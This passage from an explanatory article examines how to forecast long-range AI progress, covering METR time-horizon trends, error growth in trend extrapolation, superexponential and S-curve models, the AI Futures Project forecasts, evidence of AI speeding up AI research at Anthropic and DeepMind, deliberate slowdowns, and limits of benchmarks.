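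$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

With θ set at 0.63, meaning 63% of a shock carries over, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at nearly every distance. Doubling the squared error multiplies the typical error by about 1.4, so the 14 in the table should be nearer 20.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, which makes the agreement less impressive than it sounds. Estimates taken directly from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25. Still, no single value was guaranteed to match the errors at all twenty forecast distances. They couldn't tell whether the model is correctly specified, because most of the records are too short.

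Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, with noise of about 15%. From the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, the central forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, which hardly changes the central forecast, the same calculation gives about 1%.

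#### Breaks in the trend

A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, so that its old rate no longer applies. The cost records contain several clear examples. Farmer and Lafond did not model or remove these breaks, so the errors already include their effect. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make the technologies unpredictable.

Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the data window from four yearly changes to sixteen, about as they should if the rate were constant. If rates changed often, old data would mislead, and forecasters would do better to use only the last few years. For AI, the finding would favor METR's full record since 2019 over the steeper trend since 2024. Cotra's forecast for 2026, which was overtaken, suggests that the steeper trend has done better so far, but that is one case over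 a short period.

Beyond eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but the evidence there is thin and gets thinner with distance. Going by the lengths of the records, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for any twenty-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance are about American milk. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight leaves the overall results much the same. But among fast-moving technologies, the twenty-year tests mostly cover transistors, memory chips and solar modules.

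The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. The researchers began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They judged this from the complete records, including the years they would forecast. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into use in the late 1950s, but by 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. A real forecaster has to decide which trends to trust before knowing how they turn out, so the hindcasts probably make trend extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. METR's time horizon is subject to a milder form of the same selection, because people pay attention to it partly for having already followed a neat trend.

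#### Faster progress is noisier

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The relationship was close, accounting for 87% of the variation in noise between technologies:

$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{yearly rate of improvement}$$

Milk, at the slow end, improved by about 2% a year with noise of about 2%. DNA sequencing improved fastest, at 0.84 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, so its costs more than halved annually, and its noise was 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect in advance that faster improvement would come with more noise. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

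This weakens a common argument for trusting steep trends. METR is right that an error in *measuring* ability shifts the forecast date less when ability grows quickly, because the trend soon makes up the difference. But if real fluctuations in progress grow almost in proportion to the rate of progress, a steep trend has larger differences to make up, and the error in the date is about the same as on a slower trend.

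#### Does it help to replace the calendar with something else?

Relating progress to its causes instead of to time may not reduce the errors. Lafond and colleagues tested this with *Wright's law*, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They found that when production grows at a steady rate, the expected errors are the same as those of the calendar method. Uneven growth would have helped by making it easier to see how costs respond to production, but for most products growth had been too smooth. They also assumed that future production was known, an advantage no real forecaster has.

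The nearest equivalent for AI would be to plot ability against the computing power used in training. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading language models has doubled every six to ten months. If it has grown fairly steadily, using computing power instead of years won't make the estimate of the slope much more precise, but it would be useful for considering what happens if growth in computing power slows.

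### What a six-year record allows

In the formula, the error from future shocks grows in proportion to *t*, while the error from a wrong slope grows in proportion to *t*²/*m*. The two are equal when *t* equals *m*, and after that the error from a wrong slope is larger.

METR's original fit covers about six years. If time horizons behave like technology costs, slope error overtakes accumulated noise about six years ahead. It is twice as large as the noise twelve years ahead, and more than three times as large twenty years ahead. This is a reason for caution at about the distance where people already separate short-range from long-range forecasts.

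This calculation is inferred from a formula about costs, which Farmer and Lafond did not apply to AI. It assumes that the logarithm of the horizon follows a random walk, that the underlying rate is constant, and that yearly shocks are independent and about the same size throughout. Correlated shocks would increase both kinds of error by similar amounts and so barely move the crossing point, but a changing rate would invalidate the calculation.

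The error grows gradually, with no jump at six years. At that distance, the typical error is about 40% larger than future shocks alone would make it. Whether a forecast is still useful depends on how large the shocks are compared with the trend. If time horizons had almost no yearly noise, a forecaster could extend the line well past six years and still get a narrow range.

The crossing point also moves further out as the record gets longer. If METR or someone else keeps the record going until 2035, it would cover about sixteen years, and slope error would not overtake noise until about sixteen years ahead. Testing more models from the same six years would help much less. In a random walk, the best estimate of the yearly rate is the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them, so the points in the middle don't affect it. Extra models would reduce measurement error at the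 two ends, but only a longer record would add new information about the long-run rate.

### From a wrong rate to a wrong date

Forecasters usually want a date. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed, so any error in the doubling time is multiplied by the same number.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2024 and about seven months for the whole record. At those rates, ten doublings take 40 or 70 months, a difference of two and a half years. Twenty doublings take 80 or 140 months, a difference of five years. The gap doubles because the target is twice as far away, though the two rates are unchanged.

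An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date only once, while an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the date would have been 0.6 years later, compared with 4.8 years later if the doubling time had been twice as long.

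How far a level error shifts the forecast date also depends on the growth rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commentary on the METR trend, forecasts that AI will reach month-long tasks at the end of 2027 if the time horizon doubles every four months, and at the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the faster forecast by a few months and the slower one by about a year, because the stricter standard needs roughly the same number of extra doublings in both cases and each takes longer on the slower trend.

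The published statistical uncertainty in METR's slope alone is enough to matter at long range. Across the 95% interval for its original doubling time, ten doublings take about 4.5 to 6.6 years and twenty take about 9.1 to 13.1 years.

The choice of data adds more uncertainty. For the trend since 2019 on the original tasks, METR later gave an interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time. On the revised tasks, counting only models since 2023, the interval was 107 to 161 days, which doesn't overlap with the first. At the central estimate of 131 days, twenty doublings take a little over seven years, less than they would at the fastest pace in the original interval. Each interval assumes one choice of tasks and starting date, so a forecaster who reports only one leaves out the uncertainty about that choice.

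### METR's forecast of month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The paper's introduction instead gives mid-2031 as the end of the interval.

To get the interval, they randomly changed the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and recalculated the date each time. In some versions they resampled the tasks, and in others the repeated attempts at each task or the AI models. They also multiplied the human completion times by random errors and tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the success curves. The range of dates stayed fairly narrow because very few of the results had horizons doubling much more slowly than once every eight months.

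Fitting the trend only to 2024 and 2025 moved the date more than any of these adjustments, putting about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this version because it used only seven leading models.

They also said that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty. It doesn't account for future changes in the trend, accumulated future shocks, or whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. The calculation takes a fixed-line view. It resamples past tasks and models to measure how well the data determine a line, then extends each resulting line with no further shocks.

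The random-walk formula gives some idea of how much this matters. If the relationship between growth rate and noise among the 53 technologies also held for time horizons, one year's noise at METR's original growth rate would be about 1.4 doublings. With six years of data, a forecast four years ahead would typically miss by about three and a half doublings, or two years at the original pace. The 80% range would be about five years wide, compared with two in METR's calculation, which uses the same constant rate. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a finding about costs to test results, and to growth even faster than that of DNA sequencing.

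Events since then suggest that a two-year interval was indeed too narrow. A line that reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days would put the best horizon at under three hours in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and even the bottom of that measurement's uncertainty interval was above the line. The comparison is not exact, because the 12 hours comes from the revised tasks. If the horizon grows from 12 hours at the old rate, it reaches one month around April 2028, slightly before METR's 80% interval begins.

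The measurement was about two doublings above the line, but o3 had been nearly one doubling above it ten months earlier. AI therefore moved little more than one doubling further above the old trend in that time. By the rough estimate above, that is less than one ordinary year's noise, so the surprise doesn't by itself prove that the underlying rate has changed. Other evidence suggests it has, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported in November.

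The choice of curve matters even more for forecasts further into the future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that straight and curved trends fit the data equally well. With the straight trend, AI has a 95% probability of reaching a 125-year time horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while the 95% interval for the curved trend begins in July 2028.

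## Decide whether the trend will speed up, hold or slow down

Straight and curved trends can fit the same data, so a forecaster has to decide what shape the trend will take after the data end. It may stay exponential, slow down, or become *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Because past measurements are of limited help here, most forecasters rely on a theory of what causes AI progress.

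### How curves that agree now come apart

Suppose the METR time horizon next doubles in 7 months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before it. The time needed for *n* doublings is

$$T_n = 7\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1})\ \text{months}$$

Setting *r* to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 gives the following waits.

| Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
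|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 months | 21 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 3.8 years | 5.8 years | 9.3 years |
| 20 | 5 years | 12 years | 33 years |
| 40 | 5.7 years | 23 years | 258 years |

After 21 months, the horizon would have grown about 10-fold on the fastest curve, 8-fold on the steady one and 7-fold on the slowest. Those differences are smaller than METR's usual twofold uncertainty about a single model, so a forecaster couldn't tell from the newest model's result which curve AI was on. But the fastest and slowest curves reach their twentieth doubling 28 years apart.

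The fastest curve takes hardly any longer to reach 40 doublings than 20, because its doubling times add up to a finite total of 70 months (seven months divided by 0.1). At 70 months, the formula gives an infinite time horizon. The slowest curve never stops rising, but it takes more than two centuries to reach 40 doublings.

Some slowing curves have a ceiling. In a *damped trend*, the number of doublings each year is a fixed fraction of the number the year before. If there are two doublings next year and the fraction is 80%, there will be 6.7 doublings in the first five years, compared with ten in a steady trend. The total over all years never exceeds ten.

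### Why early data can't locate the bend

The best-known curve with a ceiling is the S-curve, which starts out looking exponential, bends and then levels off. Its usual formula is

$$H(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date of the bend, when *H* has reached half of *L*. Long before the bend, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to

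$$H(t) \approx \big(L\,e^{-kt_0}\big)\,e^{kt}$$

This is ordinary exponential growth. We can estimate *k* and the quantity in brackets from early data, but not *L* and *t*₀ separately. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, a ceiling ten times as high with a bend 23 months later would produce almost the same early measurements.

The S-curve also departs from the exponential gradually. At 10% of the ceiling, AI is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, one model's result would not clearly show the bend until AI was about halfway to the ceiling, with one doubling left. Results from several successive models would show it earlier, but probably by only a few doublings.

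*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and put the bend at 6 June 2025, which made an early plateau look plausible. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so a curve that bent then should level off at around four. But METR also published its 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and even the bottom of its uncertainty interval was above four hours. The fit failed almost at once, although AI progress could still follow an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

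The paper also suggests, without relying on the June date, that recent growth may look exponential because developers added reasoning abilities to existing language models. An improvement like that could follow its own S-curve, and continued growth would then depend on finding the next improvement.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a speed-up to the same improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Testing curves this way is better than choosing the one that fits best, but it can only test predictions as far ahead as the record goes. It may not distinguish a one-time switch to a faster exponential from a trend that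 keeps getting steeper, because both may predict the next few models well.

How much the trend has sped up also depends on the measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's recent trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and described three possible futures: the old 7-month pace, the new pace continuing, and a return to 7 months by the end of 2026. These differ mainly in the assumed cause of the faster growth.

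### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecasts when AI companies will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do their programming far faster and more cheaply than their human staff. The model has become the most closely examined attempt to include superexponential growth in an AI forecast.

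Its simpler version extrapolates the 80% time horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking about 4.5 months. The two main forecasters each gave about a 40% chance to steady exponential growth and about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. One chose a month and a half as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, while the other chose ten years.

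In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, so the curve passes any target by then from any starting point. It takes 37 months to go from a 15-minute horizon to a ten-year horizon (about 20,000 working hours), and 45 months to get there from 15 nanoseconds. Starting with a horizon sixty billion times shorter therefore adds only eight months, whereas with steady doublings it would add more than thirteen years. When a reader tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, the most common arrival year for superhuman coders was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

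A curve can be wrong at the extremes and still be a good approximation over a few years, so the main issue is what evidence supports this one. The most important of the AI Futures Project's several arguments concern the skills that long tasks require. Daniel Kokotajlo reasons that an AI which fails at longer tasks must lack some skill those tasks need. Moving from one-hour to one-week tasks takes many new skills, but moving from one-week to one-year tasks takes fewer. If AI gains the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of task length should be easier than the last. Titotal doubted this, partly because language models learn from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials and worked examples for short jobs than for long ones.

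Another argument is that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do a task of any length as well as a person, so the trend must eventually grow faster than exponentially. This depends on how the horizon is defined. METR measures the share of tasks an AI completes and doesn't compare it with how well humans would do. An AI could match people at everything and still fail half of all ten-year projects, because people fail at them too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so nobody would call it a task that mathematicians can do in seven years. After discussing this example, Kokotajlo concluded that either the definition compares AI with humans, and the trend must eventually become superexponential, or some unknown finite horizon is enough to match the best humans. He became less confident in the argument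 from infinity and more interested in the one about skills.

(The argument from infinity can even lengthen a forecast. Someone who thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI, and then learned that it takes an infinite one, would have to add waiting time.)

Titotal also checked the curves against the past. The model assumed that AI's help with research would speed up progress, even on the curve labelled exponential. When Titotal ran this assumption backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately guessed that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%. Titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

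The model's preferred version first extended scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering, along an S-curve, which required a ceiling. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best human. When titotal instead fitted the ceiling to the data, the result implied that AI had nearly reached it. Titotal also found that the simulation took its dates from the forecasters' own estimates, not from the fitted curve.

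Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before publication. He agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, which relied on the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. He also accepted that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's output. His revised model treated the 10% figure as uncertain and made his median date about two years later. But he kept the superexponential curve and raised to about 90% the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, sometimes after a period of steady doublings. Titotal saw no new evidence for this change.

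METR's researchers left superexponential growth out of their own paper's forecast. One of them explained that any such forecast would depend heavily on prior beliefs, because the data couldn't show whether each doubling should take 10% or 20% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months with a 10% reduction and after 35 months with a 20% reduction. The researchers also thought their two dates for month-long tasks, one from the recent trend and one from the full record, already covered most of their uncertainty. Leaving superexponential growth out was reasonable for a target a few years away, but it would matter much more in a forecast for the 2040s.

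### The AI Futures Model and its most sensitive number

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the new model, the time horizon grows with *effective compute* instead of calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently software uses it. The trend can therefore slow when spending slows, and speed up when AI takes over part of the research.

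The model still needs a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon gets. Thomas Kwa, who led the METR time-horizon paper, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that there is little data on this number, and that changing it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's authors replied that the date can move even further, since the model also allows doublings to get harder. With that author's other settings, making every doubling equally hard gives 2035. Another user who made every doubling equally hard got 2042.

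By August the AI Futures Project had conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree strongly about the curve. They added two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favorite, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

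An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the target and a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives a ratio of 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The present uplift is disputed. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.04 would put the automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would put it in September 2027. The gap is about two and a half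 years, compared with 22 years in Kwa's example.

Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because each method only sets how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when AI companies will have it. The doubling time for uplift also rests largely on surveys of staff at one company. The uncertainty about a slowdown remained, and Lifland's own 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

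### Inputs that may run short around 2030

People who expect a slowdown usually argue that AI progress has depended on inputs that can't keep growing at their recent pace. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four constraints that might stop the rapid growth in training compute: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays inside very large clusters. It concluded that training runs using about ten thousand times as much computing power as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Physical limits therefore probably leave room for several more years of growth, if developers can fund it.

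The power needed to sustain the trend rises quickly. AI companies planned to finish their first one-gigawatt data center campuses in 2026, each using about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Continuing the same growth would require campuses of about five gigawatts by 2028, and in mid-2025 it was unclear whether any company would build one in time.

Spending faces a similar limit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). If that doubled every year, it would reach $3.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Investors might fund that if AI were already replacing a large share of human work. Without returns on that scale, spending would have to grow much more slowly,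 and computing power would increase mainly because chips improved.

Data and people are harder to measure. Developers have improved their models by replacing ordinary web text with text that experts write for training, but they can make that switch only once. Letting a model reason for longer also improves its answers, but users pay extra for every question. Companies have hired more skilled researchers, but they can't keep speeding up hiring indefinitely.

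These limits lead some forecasters to say that transformative AI will come either by about 2030 or much later. Suppose progress keeps pace with computing power, which doubles every eight months until the end of 2030 and every two years after that. The four years to the end of 2030 would bring six doublings, and the next six would take twelve years. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs between zero and twelve more doublings, and considers each number equally likely, would give it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, or 12.5 percentage points a year, and then only about 4 points a year until 2042. Extrapolating the trend from before 2030 would miss this drop.

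The numbers in that example are invented, and the bend at 2030 is too sharp. Some inputs would run short before others, so the slowdown would probably spread over several years. A more serious objection is that software can improve without larger training runs. If AI starts to do the research that people do now, progress could stay fast after spending levels off. But testing ideas takes computing power, so a chip shortage would slow automated research too.

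### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasters who expect progress to speed up think AI will do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Until recently the evidence for this came from companies' own statements and a few small experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate for one company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that compares Anthropic's current pace of model improvement with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated roughly a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data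 on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main published measurement of a speed-up uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, scores rose 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

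The estimate also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's earlier estimate, without them, was 1.7. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

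METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low if automating more kinds of research adds a further speed-up that the data don't yet include.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

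METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because they were quick replies to informal polls and one person's extra output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for drawing conclusions from a staff survey, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

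A twofold speed-up would still require a lot of help from AI, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Better software needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, tripling the rate of software progress without more experimental computing power takes nine times the labor.

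Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported, but both figures are too rough for the match to be strong confirmation.

In the same model, a large speed-up doesn't guarantee an explosive one. Doubling the pace again, to four times the old rate, would require software progress seven times as fast as before and about 49 times the original labor. Cotra expects by default that AI will keep supplying more labor as it improves, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether better AI adds research labor faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers at METR discussed a formal model of this question in July 2026. A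 forecaster can't answer it from the twofold speed-up alone, because that could be the start of either an explosion or a faster but steady trend.

METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding also covers only those twelve months, and the limits on power and money become serious closer to 2030.

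#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which depended on the removed evidence. METR also says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole.

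Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that describing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

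Outsiders can examine the index, the interval around it and the comparison with other developers, but they have to take METR's word for the share due to AI and the lack of bottlenecks. Those two judgements matter most for a long-range forecast because they determine whether the faster pace is likely to last.

#### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect by surveying twelve senior leaders and specialists, and concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes these findings, which come from the safety report that DeepMind published in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but a person still had to edit about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that staff handed over to AI entirely rose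 from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

DeepMind's own index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more investment and computing power.

This conflicts with METR's estimate less than the two headlines suggest. A ratio of 1.3 is at the bottom of METR's range and close to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers. Six months is a short period in which to detect a change of that size, so DeepMind's result is compatible with either no speed-up or a moderate one. Anthropic may simply be ahead in using AI for research. Google's leaders have described their progress in stronger terms than the safety report did. According to Mathur, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said in November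 that AI's help in building new models was driving the models' recent leap in ability, but he gave no measurement to compare with the index.

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, we can't tell from one year of data whether it will keep accelerating or hold steady at the faster rate. The pace seems to have doubled in about a year, while on the fastest curve in the table at the start of this section it takes 35 months to double. If Anthropic's acceleration continued, progress would be faster than even that curve predicts. If new tools simply moved the company from one steady rate to another, twenty doublings that would have taken twelve years at the old rate would take six.

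The AI Futures Model allowed for AI speeding up research, but the speed-up was larger and earlier than it predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much by November. They moved their forecasts much earlier in response. Titotal was right that the original fast curve had little evidence behind it, but that was not a reason to expect a slow one.

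### Slowdowns that people choose

Governments and companies can also deliberately change the rate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. That same month, US Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

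Curves fitted to past progress don't account for a decision to slow down, because developers made that progress while competing to go faster. The AI Futures Project excludes such a decision from its forecasts. In August it assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible, and in November it assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers can easily miss these conditions and take the dates as predictions of what will happen.

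How much a slowdown delays a long-range date depends on whether it is temporary or lasting. A one-year halt would delay later dates by about a year if all research stopped, and by less if companies kept buying chips and caught up afterwards. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would reduce the growth rate, so the delay would increase with every doubling still to come. Governments might also be more likely to intervene if AI appears close to replacing its own developers.

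A forecaster can allow for this by making a separate estimate for each case and weighting it by how likely that case is. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by 2030 if developers go at full speed and a 20% chance under a lasting limit. If they think such a limit is 25% likely, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Estimating the chance of a limit is a political forecast, with no trend line to extend.

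## Check that the measured trend bears on the long-range claim

Suppose METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months until 2040. A forecast that AI will have transformed the economy by then could still be wrong, because the trend is in scores on software tests and the forecast is about what people produce and earn. Those also depend on how well AI does in real jobs, how widely employers use it and how much difference it makes there.

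In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets. They think much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates comes from people forecasting different targets, although people who share definitions and evidence still disagree a good deal. In one survey they cite, AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than their median for machines that outperform humans at every task.

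The uncertainty grows with each step. For example, a forecaster might be 80% sure that AI will reach a certain test score by 2035. If each earlier step happens, they might give a 70% chance that AI can do the corresponding real work, a 60% chance that most employers will use it by 2045, and a 50% chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 17%. But this covers only one route. AI might transform the economy through robotics or drug discovery without reaching that score, and you can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

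Adoption delays also add uncertainty. If employers might take three to fifteen years to adopt a new ability widely, the forecast date has a twelve-year range even when the forecaster knows exactly when the ability will arrive.

### What METR's tests leave out

Kwa and colleagues began their paper by saying that it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world, and proposed the time horizon to make them easier to interpret. Nine months later, Thomas Kwa wrote a note for METR about how readers were overinterpreting the paper's results, though he was still confident in the core ones.

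METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software scores the answers. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences from real work that METR's paper lists: no task involves working with or competing against another agent, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that workplace goals can change halfway through a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

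AI can't replace programmers without getting much better at programming, and the benchmark tests show that improvement. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But the tests don't show how much of the improvement carries over to a job.

Automatic scoring also biases the results, because developers train their models on the same kind of task. According to the METR note, METR could avoid overestimating real performance only by building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

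The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If horizons for screen-based work doubled every seven months, as in software, they would lag behind software by five to seven doublings, or three to four years. AI could not do a job that needs both skills until it was good enough at the weaker one.

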